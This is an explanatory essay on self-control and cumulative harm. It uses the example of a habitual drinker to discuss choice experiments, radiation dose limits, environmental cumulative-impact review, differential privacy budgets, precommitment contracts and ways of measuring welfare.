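| Nothing | 47.5% |
| The same choice again | 70% |
| A yogurt | 90% |
| A cookie | 42.5% |

Expecting to choose again had slightly more than half the effect of being guaranteed a yogurt. People who expected another cookie had no healthier snack to look forward to, and they chose much like those who expected nothing.

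In an experiment with magazines, 83 percent of people who expected a second choice began with a frivolous magazine, compared with 53 percent of those who didn't. A week later, 53 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second chose a frivolous one. Over both weeks, the first group chose frivolous magazines 68 percent of the time, and the second group 47 percent. A desire for variety alone doesn't explain this difference, because people seeking only variety should have made up for their first indulgence in the second week.

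The effect was strongest among people with good self-control. Khan and Dhar offered business students 100 rupees immediately or 175 rupees two weeks later. Of those who scored high on a test of self-control, 21 percent took the immediate payment when they expected to choose only once, but 64 percent did when they expected to make the same choice again a month later. Those who scored low took the immediate payment about two thirds of the time in either case.

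Another experiment helps reconcile these findings with Kirby and Guastello's. Khan and Dhar again offered people a cookie or a yogurt. Of those who expected no further choice, 46.6 percent took the cookie, compared with 90 percent of those who expected the same choice the next week. But when the researchers also told people that today's choice was the best indication of next week's, only 53 percent took the cookie. Expecting a series of choices makes people more careful if they think they will repeat the present one, and more indulgent if they think they will behave better next time.

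The warning was probably more accurate than most people's hopes. In the magazine experiment, 63 percent of those who expected a second choice chose the same kind of magazine both times. A sophisticated chooser, who predicts her own later choices accurately, would therefore take little comfort in having another choice next week.

The evidence for this reconciliation is still limited. Each group in the last experiment had only about 30 people, so the true difference could easily be 20 points larger or smaller than the 37 points observed (90 versus 53 percent). Khan and Dhar borrowed their warning from Kirby and Guastello, so their participants too may have guessed what the researchers wanted. The indulgent effect appeared in all of Khan and Dhar's experiments, with films, magazines, snacks and money, but the same two researchers ran them all.

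### From the laboratory to long-term health

The gambles are good evidence that people fail to combine their choices even when it would be easy. Participants saw both decisions together, and adding up the options would have revealed the better pair. Nora's drinks are spread over decades, and she never sees them all at once, so she seems even less likely to consider them together. But it doesn't follow that her drinking is a mistake. Everyone prefers an extra $10, whereas the evenings that damage Nora's health also give her time with friends, and she may have no exact rate at which she would trade health for that time.

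Snacks raise a different problem, because eating a cookie may not be a failure of self-control. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) found that most consumers don't consider it a failure to choose a tasty food over a healthy one. They do consider it a failure to make a choice that conflicts with an important long-term goal and that they expect to regret. A student who takes a free cookie may have no such goal, and one cookie will hardly affect anyone's health. Khan and Dhar found, however, that people expected to feel guilty about the cookie. This makes their experiments more relevant to Nora, but guilt over a snack is much less serious than liver disease.

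None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a habit forms. Khan and Dhar measured at most two choices, a week apart, and Hofmeyr and colleagues measured four choices over six weeks. A person who indulges today because she expects to be good next week might notice after a few months that she keeps indulging, or she might stop noticing. Khan and Dhar suggest that people with an addiction or a fixed habit may naturally see today's choice as a sign of what they will do later. If so, thinking about future choices would be less likely to encourage them to indulge.

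Some evidence connects laboratory findings to real illness. According to Stein and Madden, people who discount future money steeply are more likely to smoke, drink and be obese, and less likely to take medicine prescribed for diabetes, breast cancer or high blood pressure. These correlations don't prove that impatience causes the behaviour, since illness or addiction could make people less patient. But Stein and Madden also cite experiments in which making people more patient reduced how much they consumed or valued cigarettes, alcohol and fattening food, although not every study found this. Stillwell and Tunney report a 2002 study in which patients at drug clinics chose worse than other people in a game that tests for melioration. The study doesn't show whether they already chose this way before they took drugs.

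We might learn more about Nora's drinking from her own reactions than from these averages. If she refuses Friday's drink when asked on Monday but accepts it on Friday, present bias is a likely explanation, and more facts about her liver may not help. If she sees nothing wrong with Friday's drink even on Monday, she may be overlooking its effect on later evenings or judging it as if it were the only one. In that case, she might change her mind if someone showed her how many evenings she drank in the past year and how the drinking affected her health.

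## Can a limit on the total protect what single permissions do not?

If Nora sees how many evenings she drank last year, she may change her mind. She may also regret the number and accept the next glass anyway, since a count doesn't rule out any particular evening. A cumulative limit caps the total over a period rather than the amount at each step, so it rules out further evenings once she reaches the cap.

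### Keeping a running total

To set up a cumulative limit, Nora chooses a period, a cap B on the total, and how much each step counts toward it. She keeps a running total C and may take a step that adds c only if C + c ≤ B. A glass of wine that was permissible in March can therefore be impermissible in November, even if the wine, the company and her preferences are the same.

This makes health more like money, except that Nora's liver has no bank balance, so she has to keep one herself.

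The earlier example shows how a limit on the total differs from other rules. Suppose k evenings of drinking in a year bring k units of pleasure and cause k²/200 units of harm, and Nora drinks whenever her rule allows it.

| Rule | Evenings of drinking | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No alcohol | 0 | 0 |
| At most three glasses an evening | 365 | −301 |
| At most 100 evenings a year | 100 | +50 |

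The three-glass rule prevents very drunken evenings but allows three glasses every day. The ban protects her liver but rules out 50 units she could have had. A ban is better where the first step does much of the harm, as the first daily cigarette does in causing heart disease, or where a person can abstain but can't stop after starting.

### Radiation at work

People who work with radiation receive many small doses, and the harm, mainly cancer, may appear decades later. Most countries follow the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which limit a worker's dose to an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years and to 50 in any single year. Even when doses are below these limits, the Commission says employers should keep them as low as reasonably achievable, a principle known as ALARA.

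The single-year maximum alone would allow 250 millisieverts in five years, and the average reduces this to 100. The average alone would allow all 100 in one year. Under both rules, a worker who receives 50 in each of the first two years can receive nothing for the next three, although a new colleague may do the same job. The dose allowed over several years also depends on when the five-year period begins. A worker could receive 50 in each of the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next, a total of 200 in four years.

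The United States does not limit workers' average radiation dose over five years. Its limit for workers is 5 rem (50 millisieverts) a year, according to the American Institute of Physics. American workers have therefore depended more on ALARA, the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", to keep their long-term totals down.

In July 2026, the US nuclear regulator proposed to drop that duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* describes ALARA as too subjective and estimates that all the changes together would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The dose limits would stay the same. The law firm Pillsbury explains that employers would have to take stricter measures, such as shielding or extra planning, as doses approached the limits. The proposal would also let workers exceed some annual limits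 if their employers took certain precautions and their doses stayed within multiyear limits.

McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, asks whether doses would gradually rise towards the limits without ALARA. The commission answered that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and pointed to the remaining standards and industry practice. The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA.

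Whether a cap is enough without ALARA depends on how harm relates to dose. Current US rules rest on the linear no-threshold model, in which every extra unit of dose adds the same risk of cancer, however small the total. The limit therefore doesn't separate safe doses from dangerous ones. Going from 10 to 11 millisieverts adds as much risk as going from 50 to 51, but a cap gives no reason to avoid the first increase. The commission thinks the model may lead to excessive caution at low doses. But the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* quotes the commission's admission that no widely supported alternative is ready for use in regulation. Some of the new measures could still reduce doses, since shielding works at any level, but the general duty to ask whether a permitted dose is worth having would disappear.

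### "Individually minor but collectively significant"

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but it sets no limit on the damage. In 1978, the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, told agencies in regulations to consider cumulative impacts, meaning a project's effects added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. It said these impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over time.

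Before approving another conversion of marshland, an agency therefore had to consider the marshes already lost. In effect, it kept a running total but had no cap, so it could find the total alarming and still approve the project.

The council no longer imposes this duty. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order behind its regulations, and the council concluded that without the order it lacked the authority to bind other agencies. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal of those regulations final. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* notes that agencies still had their own rules. Many agencies have since rewritten them.

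The Supreme Court also narrowed the law in May 2025. The question in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* was whether the agency approving a proposed crude oil railway in Utah had to study the extra drilling and refining that might follow. The Court held that agencies need not study separate projects, even foreseeable ones, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable decision about how far its review should extend. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) points out that the ruling did not specifically address cumulative effects. Paterson's *After Cumulative Effects* (2026) argues that the ruling still erodes the analysis of those effects, because what an agency must examine now depends on its jurisdiction rather than on what it can foresee.

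The Department of the Interior manages much of the country's public land. Under its new *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), its bureaus "may, but are not required to" analyse the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one under review. They must still consider reasonably foreseeable effects that have a reasonably close causal connection to the project under review. The department maintains that this doesn't change what the statute requires, and says that even the 1978 definition was about the "incremental impact" of the proposed action.

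This leaves out half of the definition, which concerned the increment when added to everything else. The omission matters whenever damage grows faster than the number of projects. A bureau that examines only the increment may also judge every project minor, just as Nora may judge each glass minor.

The department treats routine actions similarly. Agencies can exempt from detailed review those categories of action that normally have no significant effect. The department now lets a bureau combine several exemptions to cover the parts of a larger project, even if no single exemption covers the whole. That would be a mistake without a further check, because actions that are acceptable separately are not always acceptable together. But the bureau must also check the whole project for unusual circumstances that could make its effects significant. This check doesn't extend to a series of separate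 projects, and the department has removed the word "cumulative" from one of the circumstances on its list.

Court decisions since 2025 leave some of the old duty in place. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)* describes a forest restoration case in which the Forest Service moved part of the work into a second project after a fire. The appeals court faulted the agency's review of the first project for ignoring the combined effects of the two. Mondaq, a legal news site, adds that the agency already had enough information about the second project to consider those effects together. That decision came shortly before *Seven County*. Afterwards, another appeals court held in a case about wild horses that an agency did not have to evaluate the effects of a separate project.

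WilmerHale found that agencies won more than 80 percent of the decisions it examined from the year after *Seven County*. Agencies could still lose if they excluded obviously adjacent projects or skipped cumulative effects altogether, but most of these cases concerned reviews under the old procedures. The firm expects the risk of losing to decline as courts begin to apply the new procedures. Congress may go further with the SPEED Act, which would limit reviews to effects that a project itself proximately causes. Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025) reports that the bill passed the House by 221 votes to 196. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* says the effects reviewed may not include those "separate in place and time".

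There is no longer a government-wide rule requiring agencies to add up minor harms. Some agencies may still have to do so under older procedures, others may choose to, and a court may object to a glaring omission.

### Privacy budgets

Computer scientists have an exact formula for a cumulative limit. Suppose a hospital lets researchers ask statistical questions about its patients without seeing their records. One researcher asks how many patients have liver disease, and the answer is 213. Another asks how many patients other than Nora have it, and the answer is 212. Neither answer alone reveals whether Nora has liver disease, but together they show that she does.

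Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, proposed a defence now known as differential privacy. The hospital adds random noise to each answer, so that any answer is almost as likely with Nora's record as without it. Write D for the database with her record and D′ for the database without it. A query has a privacy cost of ε (epsilon) if, for every possible set of answers S and every person in the database,

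P(answer in S, given D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, given D′)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number e is about 2.718. At an ε of 0 the answers would be equally likely either way and would reveal nothing about her, but they would also be useless to researchers.

When the hospital answers several queries, the costs add up:

ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

The ε values add because the probabilities of independent answers multiply, and e^ε₁ times e^ε₂ is e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Suppose each query has an ε of 0.1. One query can make an answer at most 1.105 times as likely with Nora's record as without it. For ten queries the factor is e¹, about 2.7, and for a hundred it is e¹⁰, about 22,000. If the hospital limits the total ε to 1, it answers ten such queries and refuses the eleventh, however harmless that query looks.

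The total matters because repeating a question can weaken the protection each answer gives. At a privacy loss of 0.1 per answer, the usual noise for a count has a standard deviation of about 14 patients, which easily hides one person. But if a researcher asks the same question a hundred times and averages the answers, the standard deviation falls to about 1.4, because most of the noise that protected Nora in each answer cancels out.

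The simple sum is a worst case. In *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010) proved a tighter bound for long series of queries. If the hospital accepts roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the bound fails, a hundred queries at 0.1 each have a total privacy loss of about 6.3 instead of 10. Using the tighter bound can therefore allow more queries under the same cap.

A limit on the total also has to cover a long enough period. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (Tang, Korolova and colleagues, 2017) found that each piece of data a computer sent to Apple added a privacy loss of 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day. The allowance renewed daily, so simple addition gives a total of up to 480 in a 30-day month. A daily limit with no overall cap limits only the size of each step, where a step is one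 day. Nora's annual limit has the same weakness if her liver doesn't recover between years, since 100 evenings a year for twenty-five years is 2,500 evenings.

### Keeping one's own limit

The hospital's software can block the eleventh query automatically, but Nora has to refuse the 101st evening herself, just when she would most like to make an exception.

One solution is precommitment, acting in advance to remove a later option or make it less attractive. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A sophisticated chooser, who predicts her own later choices, has good reason to precommit too. But many such devices enforce a ban better than a cap. The drug disulfiram makes people ill whenever they drink, so it would affect Nora on her first evening of drinking in the year as well as her 101st.

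Researchers have tested precommitment with contracts in which people put their own money at risk. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a urine test for nicotine after six months. Only 11 percent signed up. Smokers who were offered the account, including those who declined it, were still 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

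*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared such deposits with plain rewards among 2,538 participants in the United States. The reward programmes paid about $800 for quitting, while the deposit programmes paid $650 and returned $150 of the participant's own money.

| Offer | Accepted it | Abstinent for six months, among all who received the offer |
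|---|---|---|
| Usual care | – | 6.0% |
| Deposit programme | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Reward programme | 90.0% | 15.7% |

The deposits helped fewer people because most people declined them. Among those who would have accepted either kind of programme, the researchers estimated that deposits led to a quit rate 13.2 percentage points higher than the other kind did, so putting one's own money at risk seems to work well for people willing to do it.

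More people accepted a savings contract, which carried no penalty. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 clients of a Philippine bank an account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. About 28 percent opened one. After a year, average savings had grown 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the control group.

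These trials are good evidence that binding oneself can work, but none of the contracts limited a running total. The smoking contracts enforced a ban, which a urine test can verify. No test can distinguish 99 evenings of drinking in a year from 101, so a contract to enforce Nora's limit would have to rely on her own records.

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie argues that people control themselves without outside enforcement by using personal rules, under which they treat each choice as a test case for the whole series. For someone with present bias, the most tempting plan is to drink tonight and abstain from then on. A personal rule makes this plan less believable. If Nora breaks her rule tonight, she has evidence that she will break it tomorrow too, so she risks losing the benefit of all the evenings on which she would have kept it.

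Ainslie thinks such rules need bright lines, like "no alcohol" rather than "not too much", because people are good at finding reasons why tonight doesn't count. A limit of 100 evenings is exact, but Nora could reach December without ever having had to refuse a drink because of it. A limit of two evenings a week allows almost the same total, but she has to keep to it every week. Ainslie also warns that one lapse can destroy a person's confidence in a personal rule, and that someone who sees every choice as a precedent can become rigid and unable to enjoy a harmless exception.

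Robert Nozick offers another reason to refuse. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he argues that an act can have symbolic value beyond its effects, because it takes on some of the value of what it stands for. If refusing tonight's glass stands for refusing all the others, or for being a person who looks after herself, Nora has a reason to refuse even if this glass would do no harm and wouldn't affect what she does tomorrow. Ainslie's rule depends on a prediction, so it no longer gives her a reason to refuse if she is sure that tonight is a real exception.

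But accepting the glass could equally stand for friendship, and the idea of symbolic value doesn't tell us which symbol should count for more. Nozick recognised that symbols can mislead. People may support a measure against drugs because it expresses opposition to them, even if it doesn't reduce their use. Symbolic value helps explain how people keep to limits they have good reason to set, but it's a weaker argument for setting them.

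### Why 100 and not 101?

Nora can have a very good reason to cap her evenings somewhere between 80 and 120, and almost no reason to prefer one number in that range to the next. In her numerical example, a cap of 100 gives her 50 units and a cap of 80 or 120 gives her 48, whereas having no cap could leave her at −301. Critics can object that any cap is arbitrary, since nothing in medicine picks out exactly 100 evenings. But regulators can choose a number by comparing risks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that its 1991 rules set the limit for workers so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in other industries.

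An arbitrary limit is easy to raise, however. Before publishing data from the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau raised its planned privacy budget from 12.2 to 19.61 because users wanted more accurate figures. That may have been the right decision, since accuracy matters too, but a cap gives no protection if people raise it whenever they want to exceed it. Nora can guard against this by revising her limit only when she isn't drinking, and only for the following year.

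Going one unit over the limit does harm in some cases, contrary to a related objection. The eleventh query harms the hospital's patients by 0.1, as much as the first did, so anyone who calls it harmless would have to say the same of all the others. Nora's 101st evening makes her worse off by only 0.005 units, and if it is her sister's wedding, it may well be worth more than that.

Her reason to refuse is then that breaking the limit once may lead her to abandon it, which is like the self-torturer's reason to stop at 25 instead of 26. She can reduce this danger by planning for exceptions. She could keep five evenings in reserve, or take one from next year's allowance and record it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed extension works like this, since a worker could exceed an annual limit only while a multiyear limit still applied.

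People may also use all of what a limit allows. Someone who would have drunk on 60 evenings may feel entitled to 100, much as Khan and Dhar's participants indulged more when they expected to choose well later. So a cap should never be the only test. Nora should still ask whether drinking is worth it each evening, as employers must ask about each dose under ALARA.

She also has a selfish reason not to use up her allowance early. If she drank every evening from New Year's Day, she would reach her limit on 10 April and have to refuse at the wedding in June. If the pleasure of an evening varies evenly between 0 and 2 units, the first hundred evenings would bring her about 100 units, but the best hundred of the year would bring about 173. She could get close to that by drinking only when she expects more than about 1.45 units from an evening. Under a cap, drinking on one evening means giving up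 a later one, as well as some of her health, so she has a reason to refuse a drink long before she reaches the cap.

The most difficult objection is that some losses are hard to measure. But a cap requires less measurement than a full comparison of options, because it applies to only one side of the trade. When Nora changed jobs seven times, giving up 10 points of health for an extra €20,000 a year each time, no single move was clearly wrong. If she had resolved never to give up more than 20 points in total, she would have stopped after two moves, with 60 points and €80,000 a year, without needing an exact rate for trading health against money.

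She would still have needed a way to score her health. Radiation regulators have a similar problem because the same exposure does different damage to different organs. They use correction factors to convert each exposure into an equivalent whole-body dose, so that all exposures count towards one total. Without such a conversion, Nora could obey separate limits on drinking, smoking and lost sleep and still ruin her health.

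Where no conversion exists, a person can count something that roughly tracks the harm, such as evenings of drinking. But she may then drink a whole bottle on each of the hundred evenings she allows herself, so she should also check the value itself from time to time, for instance with a blood test for her liver. Friendship has no comparable test. Nora can decide not to cancel on a friend more than three times a year, but she could keep to that and still be poor company at every dinner.

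## Should a measure of welfare count single choices or whole runs of them?

When Nora sets herself a limit, she decides what to count. An economist who wants to know whether twenty-five years of drinking left her better or worse off must also decide what to count. The usual method counts one choice at a time.

Economists generally infer what benefits people from what they choose. In an example from Thoma, if everybody in an office prefers full-fat milk, the welfare economist recommends buying it. This method suits people who dislike paternalism, because no expert overrules the office workers. Economists can also use choices to estimate the size of a benefit. If Nora would pay up to €12 for a glass of wine that costs €8, she gains €4. If someone dislikes a change, economists look for the smallest payment that would make her willing to accept it, which is one form of compensating variation.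 A cost–benefit analysis adds up amounts like these.

If Nora drinks one such glass on 200 evenings a year for twenty-five years, she gains €4 on 5,000 occasions, or €20,000. At sixty she would pay far more than that for a healthy liver. The method can fail even for someone who overlooks nothing, though in Nora's case an economist could answer that €12 was the wrong figure because she overlooked the harm when she bought the wine.

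### When the steps don't add up to the whole

The self-torturer receives $10,000 for each of 1,000 increases in current that he can't feel. Suppose he would accept any one of these increases for a few cents. Counted one at a time, each is then almost pure gain, and together they make him better off by almost $10 million. Yet if he compares the last setting with the first, he would return the whole $10 million to undo them.

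The self-torturer's case violates the assumption that compensation adds up. For someone who values every outcome on one fixed scale, the compensation for going from 0 to 2 equals the compensation for going from 0 to 1 plus the further compensation for going from 1 to 2. The same holds for any number of steps, because the middle terms cancel as they do in the sum-of-steps argument. But the self-torturer would need more than $10 million for all the steps together, even though the payments for the single steps total almost nothing.

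Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, accept that when people choose inconsistently, the compensation for several changes together need not equal the sum of the compensations for each. They don't see this as a problem, and advise considering the changes together to work out what would compensate a person for all of them. This gives the right answer about settings 0 and 1,000. But someone must still decide which changes to group together, and a week of Nora's drinking may look as harmless as one glass.

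### Counting only the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel propose a rule for measuring the welfare of people whose choices conflict. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They disregard conditions that may influence a choice without changing what the person gets, such as the default or the moment of choosing. If Nora chooses on Monday to stay sober on Friday, and on Friday chooses to drink, the rule ranks neither option above the other.

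Rankings made this way can't form a loop. Take a coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. If an economist knows only these choices between pairs, every cup ranks below another. But suppose the drinker is also offered all three cups at once and takes the one with a single lump. The drinker has now chosen one lump over three and three over one, so the rule no longer ranks those two. One lump still beats two, and two still beats three, so only the cup with one lump has nothing ranked above it.

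The rule gives a strange result for the self-torturer because Bernheim and Rangel treat a series of decisions as a single choice among all the outcomes the series could have led to. A man who advances every week has therefore chosen setting 1,000 when he could have stayed at 0, so the rule can no longer rank 0 above 1,000, even though he would give up $10 million to go back. More generally, the rule cannot count any outcome that a person reaches through her own choices, including Nora's ruined health, as worse than another she could have reached.

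An economist can avoid this result by excluding some choices as unreliable guides to welfare. Bernheim and Rangel allow this but want economists to state such judgements openly and, where possible, justify them by objective criteria.

The rule is also weak when harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose a drink gives Nora 10 units of pleasure tonight, and abstaining would give her 14 units of health D days from now. She has only a slight present bias, counting anything that isn't immediate at 95 percent of its value. Under a result that Bernheim and Rangel prove, abstaining counts as better only if

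14 × 0.95ᴰ > 10

This is true for a delay of up to six days and false for any longer one. The 5 percent comes off once for each day because the rule covers every way of arranging the decision, including one in which Nora can reconsider daily. With periods this short, the rule would settle very little about liver disease. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that it may then settle questions about brief procrastination but not about retirement.

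### Charging for harm to a later self

Other economists are willing to favour one of a person's choices, Monday's or Friday's, over the other. They call the harm people do to their future selves through poor self-control "internalities", by analogy with externalities, which are harms to others.

In the earlier example of present bias, a drink gives Nora 10 units of pleasure and does 14 units of harm, of which she counts only half. The 7 units she ignores are the internality. A tax that cost her 7 units would make her refuse the drink, since 10 − 7 − 7 is −4, which is also what the drink is worth to her when she judges it on Monday. Every drink gets a value on the same scale, so the harm can be added up over the years.

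This correction works only if a bias caused the harm. The self-torturer has no present bias, and his preferences never change, so his internality is zero at every setting.

If we treat Nora as a series of selves, we also have to decide how to weigh them against one another. One standard test approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Rasmusen (2012) applies it to a person's present and future selves, and finds that intervention can be desirable even if the person discounts the future in the steady way economists regard as rational. But he warns that the argument depends on whether the future self controls enough income to compensate the present one, and whether the present self would accept the deal. Nora at sixty can't send money back to herself at thirty-five. At best, the younger Nora could spend some of her savings now in return for drinking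 less.

### Adding up moments

In *Objective Happiness* (1999), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed scoring how good or bad a person feels at each moment and adding the scores over time, instead of relying on the person's choices.

Suppose drinking makes Nora feel better by 1 unit an hour for three hours on each of her 5,000 evenings, a gain of 15,000 units. Ten years of illness then make her feel worse by 1 unit for every waking hour, sixteen hours a day, a loss of 58,400. By this measure, her drinking left her 43,400 units worse off. The evenings and the whole do not conflict, because the whole is the sum of what she felt. The measure can also detect the self-torturer's loss if he reports his pain often enough for the average report to rise from one setting to the next.

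People's own judgments of a period can differ from this sum. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. The longer trial involved more total pain, but most volunteers chose to repeat it rather than the shorter one. Kahneman concluded that people remember an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely neglect how long it lasted.

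An economist therefore can't evaluate Nora's twenty-five years just by asking her about them at sixty, because her answer may depend on how the last year went. But adding up how she felt at each moment leaves out anything she cares about that doesn't affect her feelings. Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly and inferring it from choices both raise serious conceptual difficulties, and prefers to define welfare by choice itself.

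### Judging a life as a whole

The philosopher David Velleman denies that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), he compares two lives with the same total of good and bad moments, one that starts badly and improves and another that starts well and declines. Most people would consider the improving life better.

Velleman explains this by saying that later events can change what earlier ones contribute to a life. He doesn't give later years more weight. Suppose a couple go through ten miserable years. If they learn from their troubles and build a happy marriage, those years were part of its foundation. If they divorce and each find happiness with someone else, the same ten years may have been a waste, although they felt no different at the time.

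On this view, nobody can fully evaluate one of Nora's evenings on the night itself, because it might turn out to belong to the start of a lifelong friendship or to the start of her decline. She therefore can't find V(k), the value of her whole situation after k evenings, by scoring each evening as it happens and adding up the scores. This doesn't refute the sum-of-steps argument, because V(k) in that argument includes whatever those evenings come to mean.

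Velleman's view includes no method for measuring how good a life is, and a satisfying story can make a loss seem less bad than it was. If Nora became a counsellor for heavy drinkers, her illness would gain meaning, but she might still have been better off healthy.

Valerie Tiberius's account in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018) fits standing values more closely. She holds that people's lives go well to the extent that they fulfil, over time, values that suit them and are compatible with one another. On this view, an assessor would ask how Nora's health, friendships and work fared over the twenty-five years. The drinking was good for her to the extent that the evenings served her friendships, but the illness counts against it, both in itself and because illness makes it harder to be a good friend or sing in a choir.

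This account comes closest to Nora's own complaint that something she always cared about has gone badly. But it needs some way to weigh health against friendship, and she may have no exact rate for trading one against the other. Andreou's categories can help, since Nora may be certain that an outcome is terrible without being able to put a number on it.

### An experiment with smartphones

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured the difference between what people choose in the moment and what they choose in advance. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through online advertisements and installed an app that recorded how long each person used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers (*Digital Addiction*, 2021).

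They randomly offered a quarter of the participants a bonus for using these apps less during one three-week period. The bonus was $50 for each hour participants cut from their average daily use, up to $150. In a separate draw, 60 percent of participants were given the option to set daily time limits for their apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants couldn't override a limit immediately. Setting limits was voluntary and unpaid.

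| Treatment and period | Reduction in daily use |
|---|---|
| Bonus, while it was being paid | 56 minutes (39%) |
| Bonus, one to three weeks after it ended | 19 minutes |
| Bonus, four to six weeks after it ended | 12 minutes |
| Time limits, average over 12 weeks | 22 minutes (16%) |

Participants kept using the apps less after the bonus ended, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. Participants' use of limits suggests poor self-control, because people with perfect self-control would have no use for them. Of those who could set limits, 78 percent set binding ones and were still using them in the final weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

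Allcott and colleagues then estimated how much less people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. The estimate was 22 minutes a day if one day's use had no effect on the next. But using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow, and including this effect raised the estimate to 48 minutes, or 31 percent of all use. More than half of the estimated excess therefore comes from the way one day's use affects the next.

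Participants knew about this effect but hardly acted on it. They correctly predicted that the bonus would reduce their use even after it ended. They knew three weeks ahead that they would receive it, so they could have cut back early to make it easier to earn. But their early cutback was only about 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who fully account for their habits. In the same way, Nora could know that drinking tonight will make her want to drink tomorrow, but ignore this when deciding whether to drink tonight.

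In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that the excess use causes a loss of about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or less than 30 cents per excess hour. Across 254 million American users, the loss is $20.3 billion a year. But people also gain from the apps, and the brief cites estimates that a single platform can be worth from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year to its American users. So people can use an app too much and still be better off with it than without it.

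Reported well-being changed only a little. The bonus raised an overall index by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better, but had no statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits raised the index by 0.04, which could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, four weeks without Facebook improved a similar index by 0.09 standard deviations. In another, five additional weeks without either Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05.

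Cutting back in one place can also do harm elsewhere. In *From Distraction to Dedication*, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025) tested an app that rewards students for not using their phones in class. Students who used it concentrated better and attended more often, but they seem to have studied less outside class, and their grades showed no statistically significant improvement. Someone who looked only at the classroom would have overestimated the benefit.

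The 31 percent figure depends on treating demand for limits as a sign of poor self-control. But people might accept a limit by mistake or to please the researchers, a concern that Allcott and colleagues take from Carrera's research on gym attendance. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered commitment contracts to 1,248 people and tested separately whether they chose inconsistently over time. Allcott and colleagues answer that their own participants kept using the limits for twelve weeks, and that those who did were more likely to show other signs of wanting to cut back.

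The experiment took place early in the pandemic, and the participants were not representative of American adults. The researchers also guided them through setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. Estimates also varied widely between people, with poor self-control adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

### Is the long view the true preference?

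Suppose a participant sets a 30-minute limit on Monday and wants an hour on Tuesday. Allcott and colleagues count the extra half-hour as a mistake. Why should they trust Monday's choice over Tuesday's?

Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't show which choices a measure of welfare should count. Some people would trust the choice made in advance, because temptation doesn't distort it, while others would trust the choice made in the moment, because a person fully appreciates what the pleasure is like only then.

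Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to trying to find a true preference behind inconsistent choices. They discuss an experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, whatever the time of delivery. The time of choosing seems a poor reason to prefer a Mars bar to an apple next week, but this doesn't show which is the right choice.

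Perfect reasoning might not reveal a hidden preference that could serve as the standard for a person's right choice. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give and how much good the fruit would do. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, he makes no error by following his inclination to take whichever is at the front.

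Infante and colleagues conclude that many economists picture people as having an "inner rational agent" trapped in a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology does not support this picture. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity. Their paper is about measuring welfare and leaves open how paternalistic governments should be, but it weakens the claim that a policy merely helps people get what they really want.

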